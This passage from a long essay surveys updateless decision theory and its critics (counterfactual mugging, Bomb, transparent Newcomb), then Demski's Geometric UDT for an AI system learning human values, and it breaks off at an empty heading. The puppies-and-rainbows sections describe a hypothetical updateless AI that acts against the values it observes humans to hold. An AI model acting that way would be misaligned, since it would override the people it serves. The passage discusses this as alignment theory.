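The bottom row shows the newcomer's case. By the time she can bind herself, she already knows the coin landed tails, and under both theories she should keep her money. Committing now could still help her in later games, but it gives her no reason to pay in this one.

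Scott Garrabrant has two objections to explaining updateless behaviour as what the "Son of X" would do, meaning whatever an agent following decision theory X would turn itself into. First, working out what that is may be harder than understanding X. Second, the reasons for accepting X need not be reasons for admiring an agent that no longer follows it. One can answer that anyone who trusts the decisions X produces should also trust the decision to replace X, but this helps only an agent that made that decision in time.

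### Caring about the world where the coin landed heads

The newcomer might care what happens in the heads world even though she never committed to anything. Suppose she gives probability e to the existence of such a world, where Omega is now predicting her, and values money there as much as money here. Under EDT, if she pays, that is evidence that her counterpart there receives $10,000. Paying is therefore worth 10,000e − 100 dollars, which is positive when e exceeds 0.01.

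Nesov stipulated that the coin landed the same way in practically all quantum branches, so she would need some other reason to believe that the heads world exists, such as the view that every possible world is real. If she does believe it exists, she pays for much the same reason that identical programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the benefit goes to someone else she cares about.

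This reason does not persuade a CDT agent, because nothing she does here can cause anything in the heads world. Nor does it persuade someone who doesn't care about that world, as DiGiovanni says he doesn't. It also fails if Omega replaces the coin with a fact of arithmetic. Suppose the prize depends on the trillionth digit of pi being odd, and she knows it is even. Then no possible world contains the prize, and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls it nonsensical to care about an impossible one.

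### Suspecting that you are the simulation

Omega may make its prediction by simulating the newcomer, in which case she might be the simulation. Suppose she assigns probability s to being the simulation and cares about the real person's money. Paying brings the real person $10,000 if she is simulated and costs $100 if she is real. She should pay if 10,000s exceeds 100(1 − s), which is true when s is above about 1 per cent.

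Even a CDT agent can accept this calculation without an earlier commitment, since a simulated payment causes Omega to give the prize. But the calculation conflicts with the stipulation that Omega is always honest, because it assumes that Omega may tell a simulated person the coin landed tails when it landed heads.

The argument can also fail because of how Omega runs the simulation. Fully simulating a complex mind takes a lot of computation, so Omega might use a cruder simulation that would not always give the same answer. Omega might also change what the simulated agent wants. If the real agent wants paperclips, Omega can simulate one that reasons in the same way but wants staplers. The real agent then knows from its own preferences that it is not the simulation, and the simulated agent does not want to help anyone make paperclips.

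Another difficulty is how an agent should treat its own existence as evidence. One rule, the self-indication assumption, favours worlds with more observers in the agent's position. Another, the self-sampling assumption, has the agent reason as if it were a random member of some class of observers. According to the post, EDT combined with the first rule, or CDT with the second, can lead an agent to accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that look acceptable separately but guarantee a loss together.

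### Rejecting the alternatives

Someone might instead arrive at UDT by elimination. She rejects CDT because it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She then rejects EDT because of *Smoking Lesion*, an imaginary case in which a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Critics usually think EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be a sign of cancer. She returns to EDT when she hears the *tickle defence*, the argument that her urge to smoke already gives her the bad news, whether or not she smokes.

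Neither theory recommends paying in a mugging that depends on a digit she has always known. She can count this as a failure only if she already thinks paying is the way to win, and someone who knows the digit can just as naturally say that keeping the $100 is.

The post's author puts more weight on another complaint, that theories which update rely on dubious rules about one's own existence. UDT avoids these rules by never updating. A commenter doubted that anyone can escape the issue, because to judge how probable a world is given that you exist, you must say how probable your existence would be if that world were actual. Never updating has strange implications too. The failings of other theories support UDT only if its own are no worse, and its critics think they are.

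### A bomb in plain view

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the moral philosopher Will MacAskill, describes a case in which sticking to a policy is far worse for the agent than losing $100. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, is a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent considers what would follow if its decision algorithm gave a different output in its situation.

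You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

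Under CDT and EDT, you should take Right and pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take Left, and the same holds under UDT if the simulated you also saw a bomb there. A policy of taking Left despite the bomb kills you in one case in 10²⁴ and otherwise costs nothing, while a policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless you value your survival at more than $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴).

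MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: someone who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would lead to, should choose the act with the highest utility. He anticipates the reply that nobody should be completely certain of anything, and says a similar principle for near-certainty would be enough.

In the comments, Demski replied that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that agents who take Left do better than agents who take Right. On his view, complaining about the bomb is like losing a bet at those odds and then calling it irrational. But the comparison is incomplete, because the gambler can't withdraw her bet once the dice have fallen, while the person looking at the bomb can still save her life for $100.

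MacAskill also gave a more ordinary example, in which someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, tastes both, and finds that she prefers hummus. Surely she should not choose avocado just because her prior favoured it. Demski replied that UDT doesn't imply that she should, because the best policy under her prior was to eat whichever she turned out to prefer. This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where the best policy under the prior kills the agent.

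### Dai's unanswered chooser

Dai thought that a version of the objection worked against UDT as a theory for people. He first considered what the predictor's simulation had seen. If it saw an empty Left box, it would take that box. A real person who sees a bomb in Left then knows that the predictor made one of her rare mistakes. Her prediction did not depend on what he would do on seeing a bomb, so UDT also tells him to take Right.

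In the difficult version, the simulation sees a bomb. A selfish person who sees the bomb can't tell whether he is real or simulated. If he is simulated, he will cease to exist as soon as he chooses, so his choice makes no difference to him. If he is real, taking Left will burn him to death, so he takes Right. UDT can't reproduce this reasoning because its utility function can't include indexical values.

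A commenter replied that before opening his eyes, this person would have wanted to bind himself to taking Left, so his trouble comes from failing to make a useful commitment. Dai agreed, but pointed out that the person could answer that he never made that commitment and that, given his selfish values, taking Right was now rational. Dai was "not sure how to reply to that" unless someone could show that such values are wrong.

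The first three reasons do not apply to this chooser. He made no commitment, does not care about other worlds, and would gain nothing from helping a real counterpart if he were the simulation. The commenter suggested that the chooser could adopt UDT on the spot, with a fixed utility function that counts only people who have seen the bomb without having made a commitment. He would then take Right. Dai saw nothing wrong with this but said the chooser would have exchanged his selfishness for a different and perhaps alien kind. Dai also doubted that people can make such commitments binding without technology for altering themselves.

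### Success on average

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* grew out of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He considers someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay but not infallible, and the victim is sure she will never face anything like this again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

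Defenders of FDT and UDT often argue that agents who follow their policies end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. *Transparent Newcomb* illustrates this. Both boxes are transparent, and the small one always contains $1,000. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the large box full, would leave the small one. Suppose Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, and every agent who sees an empty large box takes the small one.

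| What the agent does on seeing a full box | Average over everyone who plays | If the large box is full | If the large box is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the large box | $990,010 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both | $11,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who takes only the large box does far better on average because she nearly always finds it full. But an agent who already sees that the large box is full gets $1,000 more by taking both.

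Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but in a January 2019 comment he denied that this is an adequate test of a decision theory. He thought it somewhat better to compare how the theories do in many different problems, "no matter how these problems came about". That test compares taking one box with taking both separately for a full box and an empty box, and taking both never does worse. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove this was the right test.

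He also argues that FDT agents don't always do better, even over their whole lives. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT advises him to have children. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and lives happily. The same objection applies to UDT insofar as father and son run the same computation.

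Schwarz suggests changing the agent's values instead to get the benefits of refusing blackmail. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather see both parties ruined than submit, so blackmailers have no reason to target her. Twins who care about each other's prison sentences will both stay silent, even under CDT. These agents act on what they now want and never have to follow a ranking they do not hold. They would still take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

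### Judging acts and judging policies

Perhaps UDT and its rivals answer different questions. MacAskill distinguishes the standard for judging whether an act is right from the procedure one should use to choose. In chess, for example, the standard is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. He proposes that one theory, such as CDT, can assess acts, characters and rules separately, each by its expected utility. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even when a cooperative character is the right one to have, because other people can recognise it or the player will play again.

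On this view, the payer in the counterfactual mugging has a good disposition that leads her to act irrationally, and nobody needs to choose between UDT and CDT. However, the newcomer still has to decide whether to pay Omega, and MacAskill's theory implies that she should refuse. It also implies that she shouldn't adopt a disposition to pay, because becoming a payer after tails will cost her $100 and can't cause a prediction that Omega has already made. Separating acts from policies may explain why one would admire a person who pays, but it gives the newcomer no reason to become one.

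Arif Ahmed has argued that acts and plans are harder to separate than this. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* reports that he starts from the principle that you should not choose an act if you know it will leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. This principle supports taking both boxes, and Ahmed claims that whatever makes it plausible also supports the same rule for sequences of choices. An agent who follows CDT breaks the rule for sequences by taking both boxes and then betting that the predictor was right, so Ahmed considers the rule for single acts unmotivated. Schwarz replies that the agent never gets to choose a sequence as a whole. His reply also applies to policies, since the newcomer can't now choose what she would have been like before the toss.

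### How an agent gets into a problem

Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* argues against treating each decision theory as the answer to a separate question. Someone giving advice may think of a decision problem as a set of beliefs and values together with some available acts, which Demski calls a *decision-point*, but he thinks a designer needs more. A *decision procedure* takes in decision-points and returns acts. Demski defines a *decision problem* as something that takes in a decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. The problem may call the procedure several times, as when Omega makes a prediction, but it has no access to the procedure's code.

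Anyone who poses a problem must therefore explain how an agent using a given decision procedure could face it. Smoking Lesion does not meet this requirement for CDT. In the problem, smokers get cancer more often, but people who follow CDT smoke whether or not they have the lesion. If everybody followed CDT, smoking would not indicate who has the lesion. An agent that knows it follows CDT must either disbelieve the statistics or conclude that they do not apply to it.

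Demski considers Transparent Newcomb a proper problem, although it can seem to have the same fault, since a perfect predictor would never show a full box to an agent who would take both. Omega can work out what any procedure would do on seeing a full box, fill the box or leave it empty accordingly, and let the agent choose. Demski offers two conditions that might explain the difference, both of which require *calibration*, meaning that the beliefs the problem gives the agent match the facts the problem produces.

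*Observation calibration* requires that, each time the decision procedure is consulted, the agent's probabilities equal the true probabilities given the observation it receives. The condition doesn't apply to an observation that has no chance of occurring. An agent who would accept both boxes falsely believes that the box is full when Omega imagines the agent seeing it full. This doesn't violate the condition, because no such agent ever really sees a full box.

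*Subjective-state calibration* also counts the occasions that Omega only imagines. Across all the occasions when the agent holds a given set of beliefs, its confidence in each belief must match how often that belief is true. The agent who would take both boxes now fails the condition, because it believes the box is full on an occasion when it is not. Demski fixes this by having the agent know only that it sees what looks like a full box.

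The repair changes what an updating agent should do. An agent that would take both boxes sees an apparently full large box only when Omega is imagining it, so if its beliefs were calibrated, it would be certain that it was imaginary. Leaving the small box would then cause Omega to fill the large one. Even a CDT agent would leave the small box, provided it cared about the real agent's money.

Observation calibration favours UDT because it allows Omega to imagine observations that never occur and does not require the agent to suspect this. Judged by average results on such problems, the best procedures take one box in Transparent Newcomb and pay in the counterfactual mugging. Subjective-state calibration favours agents who update because it ensures that they have the information they need. Demski prefers observation calibration because he considers it more general, but says he could come to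 think that each can express everything the other can.

Demski's definition also supports his answer to Bomb. He had told MacAskill that nobody should state a decision problem without specifying how agents come to face it. However people come to face Bomb, those who would take Left will extremely rarely see the bomb. Demski's definition takes account of how a problem came about, which Schwarz deliberately leaves out of his test. Someone who shares Schwarz's view can accept that Demski's definition is a good test for designs but deny that it settles what the newcomer should do.

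David Lewis resisted limiting decision theory to agents who know themselves well, because a partly rational person may also need to know what to choose. Demski replies that designers do not deliberately build in flaws, and that it is unfair to blame a theory for poor results when the agent's beliefs misdescribe the problem. But he grants that real agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances, and he would eventually like to replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent can learn.

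### The missing prior

Demski concedes that UDT does not define one procedure that is best in all observation-calibrated problems, though it does define a best procedure for each one. A decision-point contains only the agent's present beliefs, but UDT requires the prior those beliefs came from.

In the No-mega case, two agents can have identical present beliefs and yet should act differently under UDT. One agent gave a prior probability of 0.2 to meeting No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, and the other gave it 0.5. Each then meets Omega, learns that No-mega doesn't exist, and sees the coin land tails. Under UDT, the first agent should pay and the second should refuse, because refusing is the better policy once the prior probability of No-mega exceeds roughly one third.

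EDT can give both agents a recommendation using only their present beliefs, and CDT can too if it also has information about causes. UDT needs a prior, which has to come from somewhere else. Demski thinks this is a minor drawback for an idealised agent that comes with a prior, and suggests that a decision-point could include the prior alongside the agent's current beliefs. But the newcomer may have no definite prior to include, because she never thought about Omega before today. She must construct one after learning the result that the prior is supposed to exclude.

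### Decisions that share a purpose

Demski's other argument, which does not depend on calibration, starts from the observation that the parts of a living thing tend to serve common ends. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. He sees an agent as a collection of decisions held together in a similar way. Good advice should therefore not put an agent's decisions in conflict, which can happen when acts and policies are judged separately.

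He suggests testing for such conflict by asking whether another procedure would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that it would be better by the agent's preferences at one or more decision points and worse at none. Two copies who defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma fail this test, because both would do better under a procedure that cooperates.

Hedden would deny that rationality requires any such unity over time, and a fact about how organisms work does not by itself show that a person with conflicting aims reasons badly. Even if one grants Demski's principle, the newcomer's paying is not a Pareto improvement on refusing, because it leaves her $100 worse off by the preferences she has after tails.

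Demski accepts that an agent may refuse. In a tentative extension of his view, the agent can be uncertain about what it ought to care about, and that uncertainty can include how the coin landed. If the newcomer cares only about the world she turns out to be in, refusing does not conflict with any purpose her decisions share. She would have such a purpose, and a reason to pay, if she also cared about what happens when the coin lands heads.

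## Bargaining between worlds with different values

An agent that is unsure what it ought to care about can keep the same values after it finds out, if its utility function allows for every answer from the start. For example, a woman buying a present for her nephew wants him to enjoy it. When she hears that he has gone off trains and now loves dinosaurs, her ranking of the toys in the shop reverses. Her values haven't changed, because she always gave a high score to "he loves dinosaurs and gets one" and a low score to "he loves dinosaurs and gets a train".

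Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) applies this idea to uncertainty about one's own values or those of the people one acts for. He had in mind a very capable AI system that must learn human values because humans can't write them down. Learning sounds like updating, which UDT never does, so he asked whether an updateless system could learn values at all.

### Puppies and rainbows

In his example, humans value either puppies or rainbows, each with a prior probability of one half. In rainbow-world, where humans value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe full of puppies is worth nothing. In puppy-world, puppies are worth 90, because it is harder to fill a universe with them, and rainbows are worth nothing. The system can identify which world it is in within three seconds of starting.

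Its utility function scores a world by rainbows if humans there value rainbows, and by puppies if they value puppies. The function stays the same whatever the system observes. Making rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world has an expected utility of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows has an expected utility of 50, always making puppies 45, and making the wrong thing in each world 0.

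UDT therefore selects the policy of matching the world, and the system behaves as if it had updated. As in Dai's urn example, this works because what the system does in one world does not affect the score in the other.

### Nosy neighbours

The result depends on each value applying only to its own world. Demski calls values that also apply to other worlds *nosy neighbours*, a name he credits to a contributor called Diffractor. Someone with nosy puppy-loving values wants puppies everywhere, including in worlds where humans prefer rainbows.

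A utility function that scores one world at a time can still express such values, because a world can contain facts about other worlds. Somebody in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and the score for puppy-world could count the simulated puppies. Even the simulation may be unnecessary, since a mathematical description of rainbow-world exists whichever world is real. Anyone who cares what happens in the Game of Life (a mathematical universe of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules) even when no computer is running it already has nosy values. Beliefs can have the same effect, since a puppy-lover has reason to care about both worlds if they believe that Omega creates or destroys puppies in puppy-world according to what it predicts would happen in rainbow-world.

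Suppose that each value counts the other world exactly as much as its own. The four policies then have these scores:

| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Match the world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make the wrong thing in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |

UDT now recommends making rainbows whichever world the system observes, because in either world making rainbows adds ½ × 100 = 50 to the expected utility and making puppies adds ½ × 90 = 45. A system in puppy-world therefore makes rainbows even though it knows that humans there want puppies.

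At even odds, always making rainbows beats matching only if the values are very nosy. If each counts the other world at a fraction n of its own, always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + n), which exceeds the 95 from matching only when n is above 0.9. If the prior is lopsided, the values can be less nosy. With a probability of 0.8 for rainbows, matching is worth 98 and always making rainbows is worth 80(1 + n), so n need only exceed 0.225.

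The system has kept its utility function and its ranking of policies constant, as UDT requires. Its behaviour resembles paying in the counterfactual mugging, except that it serves a set of values that, according to the evidence, humans do not have.

A designer could give nosy values a probability of zero. Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy. He calls the alternative "nice neighbours", and a commenter made a similar point about the name: such neighbours do not care if everyone around them is being tortured. Another commenter proposed telling the system to prefer that its own outputs match the values it observes, rather than that they be right across all worlds. That would restore learning, but only by giving the system values that are not nosy, even if human values are.

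### Sharing the gains

Demski's own solution treats the choice of policy as a bargain between *value hypotheses*, the different possibilities for what is truly valuable. He borrows a rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining. A party's gain from a deal is how much better it does than if the talks failed, and the rule selects the deal for which the product of the parties' gains is greatest. For the same total gain, the product is larger when the split is more even. For example, gains of 5 and 5 give 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give 9.

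Geometric UDT works in three steps:

1. Divide the prior into value hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
2. Find the policy that an agent who updates would follow, and make this the fallback, π₀.
3. Among the policies that score at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis, choose the policy π that maximises

[EU(π given H₁) − EU(π₀ given H₁)] × [EU(π given H₂) − EU(π₀ given H₂)] × …

The restriction in the third step is needed because two losses multiply to a positive number, as a commenter noticed about Demski's formula, which leaves the restriction unstated. If the system made nothing, the rainbow score would fall by 100 and the puppy score by 90, and the product of the two changes would be 9,000.

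When both hypotheses are nosy, the fallback is to match the world, with scores of 100 and 90. No other policy raises both scores. If the system devotes a share x of its total effort to rainbows, the scores are 200x and 180(1 − x). The first exceeds 100 only if x is above one half, and the second exceeds 90 only if x is below one half. The system therefore keeps to the fallback and makes puppies for people who want puppies.

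Trade becomes possible if each world is better at producing what the other values. Change the example so that rainbow-world can yield either 100 rainbows or 180 puppies, and puppy-world either 200 rainbows or 90 puppies. Each item is worth 1 under the hypothesis that values it, wherever it is:

| Policy | Rainbows in total | Puppies in total | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the world (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 0 |
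| Swap production | 200 | 180 | 100 × 90 = 9,000 |
| Always rainbows | 300 | 0 | Excluded |
| Always puppies | 0 | 270 | Excluded |

Under Geometric UDT, the system makes puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world. Observers in either world would think it had misread its evidence, but both hypotheses score twice as high as they would if it made rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world.

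At even odds, ordinary UDT also swaps, because swapping has an expected utility of 190, compared with 150 for always making rainbows. The two theories give different results when the prior favours rainbows strongly enough. For example, if the probability of rainbows is 0.8, swapping is worth 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 180 = 196 and always making rainbows is worth 240, so ordinary UDT makes no puppies anywhere, while Geometric UDT still swaps.

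Demski also offers a version that raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's prior probability. If rainbow-world has probability 0.8 and puppy-world 0.2, the product is greatest when puppy-world makes rainbows and rainbow-world makes rainbows with probability one-fifth and puppies otherwise. The rainbow score is then 220 and the puppy score 144. More probable values get a larger share, but the puppy score is still well above the 90 that updating would give.

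These powers also keep the result from depending on how someone counts the hypotheses. If a designer listed the rainbow hypothesis three times under different names, the unweighted product would give scores of 212.5 and 157.5 instead of 200 and 180, even though the designer's beliefs had not changed. The weighted product would give the same scores as before, because the three copies split one probability and their powers add up to the original power.

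### What the fallback does

The bargain is a metaphor, because hypotheses do not negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's rule to a person torn between moral theories, and point out that no fact determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They consider several fallbacks, including the lowest score available under each theory, and a lottery that picks which theory to follow, with each theory's probability equal to the person's confidence in it.

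In the nosy case, the choice of fallback has large effects. Suppose again that the prior probability of rainbows is 0.8. If the fallback is a score of zero under both hypotheses, the weighted rule makes rainbows with probability 0.8 in each world, giving scores of 160 and 36. The lottery gives the same result. With Demski's fallback, the scores remain 100 and 90, because an agent that updates makes puppies whenever it is in puppy-world, however low that world's prior probability was. The fallback is therefore what protects puppy-lovers, and the product only divides whatever gains remain.

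Demski argues that his theory is still a form of UDT. Its policies are Pareto-optimal when the gains from trade are real, so the complete-class theorems imply that each one maximises expected utility under some prior. He calls it the *fair prior*, as opposed to the *honest prior*, which expresses the agent's actual beliefs. In the nosy case, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 0.47. All four policies are then worth about 94.7, so matching is as good as any.

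However, the fair prior depends on what can be traded. In the case where the worlds are better at making each other's goods and the honest probability of rainbows is 0.8, the weighted policy requires a fair probability of 9/14, or about 0.64. So the agent, like Garrabrant's couple, uses different weights in different problems, even if its beliefs are the same. This is why Demski can call his rule compatible with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, while Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that Nash's rule violates independence.

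### Whether making rainbows was a mistake

One commenter on Demski's post saw nothing wrong with making rainbows everywhere. If neither hypothesis's values depend on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter suspected that the example seems troubling because it leaves out real people's desire to follow a good process for discovering what is valuable. On this view, a correctly built system would follow that process instead of weighing puppies against rainbows.

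Demski replied that "50 per cent puppies, 50 per cent rainbows" could mean two things. It might be the best description of what people want, in which case he agreed that the system should make rainbows. Or it might describe their uncertainty about true values they can't yet articulate. Then it would be best for them if the system satisfied those values, whichever they are, and Geometric UDT comes close to doing so if the system learns well.

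The commenter answered that nosiness makes this distinction irrelevant, because if each possible set of true values gives equal weight to both worlds, maximising expected utility still favours rainbows. Demski then compared his approach to that of a statistician who looks for guarantees about an unknown quantity instead of averaging over guesses. His main argument was that "you know Geometric UDT is better according to your true values, whatever they are".

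That claim holds only against some alternatives. Judged by the true values, Geometric UDT never does worse than an updating system, because the fallback guarantees it. But it does worse than always making rainbows if the true values are nosy and favour rainbows, scoring 100 instead of 200. It does better only if humans value puppies, scoring 90 instead of 0.

The claim is more plausible if one considers only the actual world. If the system always makes rainbows, that world gets 100 rainbows if humans want them and nothing they want if they prefer puppies. Matching what humans want does as well in the first case and better in the second. But considering only the actual world assumes that the true values are not nosy. In an earlier draft that he posted with his reply, Demski called making rainbows for puppy-lovers an avoidable catastrophe, then seemed to notice this difficulty. He wrote that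 the case for tying a system's values to ours relies on those values not being nosy.

The remaining argument is for caution. People who put a human-built system in charge of the universe might accept a lower expected score to ensure it doesn't disregard their values altogether. This is a reason to judge a policy partly by its worst results, but not for someone who accepts expected utility under the honest prior.

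### Values that are exact opposites

Demski himself pointed out a defect in Geometric UDT. It appears when the case with trade includes a third hypothesis, on which each rainbow scores −1. Swapping production raises the number of rainbows from 100 to 200, so it now raises the score on one hypothesis and lowers the score on another by the same amount.

The system could still improve on the fallback by making 180 puppies in rainbow-world and tossing a coin in puppy-world between 200 rainbows and 90 puppies. This leaves the expected number of rainbows at 100 and raises the expected number of puppies from 90 to 225. The puppy hypothesis gains 135 and the other two gain nothing, so the product of the gains is 0 × 0 × 135 = 0. The product for the fallback is also 0, so the rule ranks the two options equally.

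A commenter asked whether this meant that a single pair of opposed hypotheses spoils the whole bargain, and Demski agreed that it did. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no Pareto improvement exists, and he expects machine learning to often produce sets of hypotheses this broad. He suggests that the policy might need to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true human values. Someone would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out.

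Bargaining may work well between values that conflict sharply but aren't exact opposites. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives the example of Jane, who divides her confidence equally between a theory on which more births make the world better and one on which they make it worse. If she splits her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Buying bed nets that protect children from malaria is better than this split under both theories, although neither ranks it first. Suppose the fertility charity scores 10 and −10 under the two theories, the contraception charity −10 and 10, and bed nets 3 each. If the fallback scores 0 under both, the product of the gains from bed nets is 9, and no mixture of the options has a higher product.

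### Deals that nobody made

The gains also depend on how many decisions a single deal covers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who finds two moral theories equally plausible. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a fixed sum to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. The first theory gives most weight to preventing extinction, and the second to not killing.

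If Jenny treats the two choices separately, she tosses a coin for each under Nash's rule, because the theories disagree on both. With the scores Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assign, this gives an average of 0 under each theory. If she treats the two choices as one, she can follow each theory on the matter to which it gives more weight. She then lets two people die and spends the money on extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories.

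UDT takes the second approach to its limit, since one policy covers every decision in every world. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a calculation that includes everything completely impractical. Under Nash's rule, smaller calculations can give different answers, and they count this against the rule. They tentatively prefer a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which averages the theories' scores, weighted by the person's confidence in each theory. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open whether this or Nash's rule is better.

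Wei Dai had found another uncomfortable result of large deals in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014). Tom wants as much happiness as possible over the whole future, and Eve cares about herself and mostly about the near term. Both think the universe is equally likely to support a limited amount of computation or a vastly larger amount. They could agree that Tom will give Eve $1 million if the universe turns out to be the limited kind, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be the larger kind. Tom accepts these unequal terms because money could do far more good, by his values, in the larger universe.

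Tom's and Eve's values could also belong to one undecided person. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a parliament whose delegates represent different moral theories. Dai realised that the delegates would make the same trade, exchanging votes in one kind of universe for votes in the other. The best current estimates suggest that our universe is limited, so the delegates who care about the distant future would already have traded away their influence here. The person would now have to act mainly on the other delegates' values, despite having learned nothing against the theories that lost influence.

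He never made such a deal, so he has to decide whether to honour one he would have made. A commenter argued that learning the size of the universe should push a philanthropist the same way without any imaginary deals, because long-term projects offer less in a limited universe. That argument explains a shift in spending, but the deal also takes votes from one side. Dai knew of no specific argument against "doing the UDT thing here", but he distrusted the conclusion because it was counterintuitive, because UDT might be wrong, and because nobody knew what its mathematics implied for humans.

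One reply to Dai is that deals should bind a person only if the delegates would have made them knowing what they know today. Tom would never have promised Eve $1 million had he known the universe was limited, so his delegates keep their votes. But both sides then lose the benefit they expected from trading. Dai noted that without trade, a person can end up choosing an option that some theories rank below the alternative and none rank above it.

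### Preferences about this world only

Scott Garrabrant separates local preferences from those that extend to other worlds. He imagines a person who is devoted two thirds to saving the world and one third to playing video games. There are five kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour of effort in world 5 is five times as likely to save it as an hour in world 1. The person cares equally about saving each world.

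If we treat the wish to play games as one party whose utility is total playing time across all five worlds, Nash's rule assigns play to the worlds where effort achieves least. The person plays all the time in worlds 1 and 2, and never in the other three. Garrabrant thinks this exploits the person in world 5, who wants to play games there and gains nothing from games in world 1. He therefore replaces the single party with five, each with a fifth of the original weight and a utility that depends only on playing time in its own world.

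| World | Time spent saving it, if play is one shared goal | Time spent saving it, if play is five local goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | None | 1/2 |
| 3 | All | 2/3 |
| 4 | All | 3/4 |
| 5 | All | 4/5 |

Someone who spent two thirds of their time in each world on saving it would do as much good, with hours weighted by their effect, as someone who followed the last column. Following the last column allows more play in total, about 2.3 worlds' worth instead of 1.7. But the person in world 5 then plays for only a fifth of the time instead of a third, and no amount of play in other worlds makes up for that.

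Garrabrant allows this sacrifice because he measures gains from a fallback in which the person never plays and never saves anything. Demski's fallback would prevent it, because his fallback is what an agent who updated would do: bargain within each world and spend two thirds of the time on saving it. In each world, the part of the person that wants to play would then be guaranteed a third of the time, and the total good achieved could not fall either, so no change could satisfy everyone. Garrabrant himself mentions a possible argument for playing more, similar to the objection to paying Omega: the parts of the person in other worlds that want this world saved are not here to enforce their preferences.

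### Which facts count as moral facts

Demski later made this kind of bargaining part of his view that an agent's decisions should share a purpose. He groups the possible worlds by what the agent might turn out to care about, and requires the agent's policy to be Pareto-optimal for those groups. The size of the groups then determines how closely the agent follows UDT.

At one extreme, the agent is certain what it values. There is only one group, containing every possible world, so the agent follows UDT and pays in the counterfactual mugging. At the other extreme, every fact is a moral fact, including which way the coin landed. The agent then has one hypothesis on which only heads worlds matter and another on which only tails worlds matter. An updating agent refuses to pay, so the fallback is worth 0 under both hypotheses. Paying is worth 10,000 under the first but −100 under the second, which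 is less than the fallback, so an agent following Geometric UDT also refuses. Demski describes the first extreme as full updatelessness and the second as full updating, with most agents presumably somewhere between them.

The first extreme fits Demski's description better than the second. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other result. An updating agent that treats its two answers as unrelated refuses both times and gets nothing, whereas paying both times is worth $9,900 under each hypothesis. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out refusing both times, even for an agent that cares only about the world it turns out to be in. Demski would have to drop the Pareto requirement at the second extreme to make the agent update fully, though he says he has not worked out the picture completely.

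## Whether the prior should also stay fixed

Even an agent that is certain of its values needs a prior to rank policies. A UDT agent keeps its ranking constant by never revising that prior, so an agent that starts with a foolish prior will keep using it to make decisions.

Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* had proposed a rule much like UDT's. An agent should find the plan with the highest expected utility according to its *initial credences*, the probabilities it started with, and perform the act that plan now prescribes. A person can hardly apply this literally, because as an infant she had no opinion about coins. Like the newcomer to UDT, she would have to construct a prior late in life.

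### A mugging on a digit of pi

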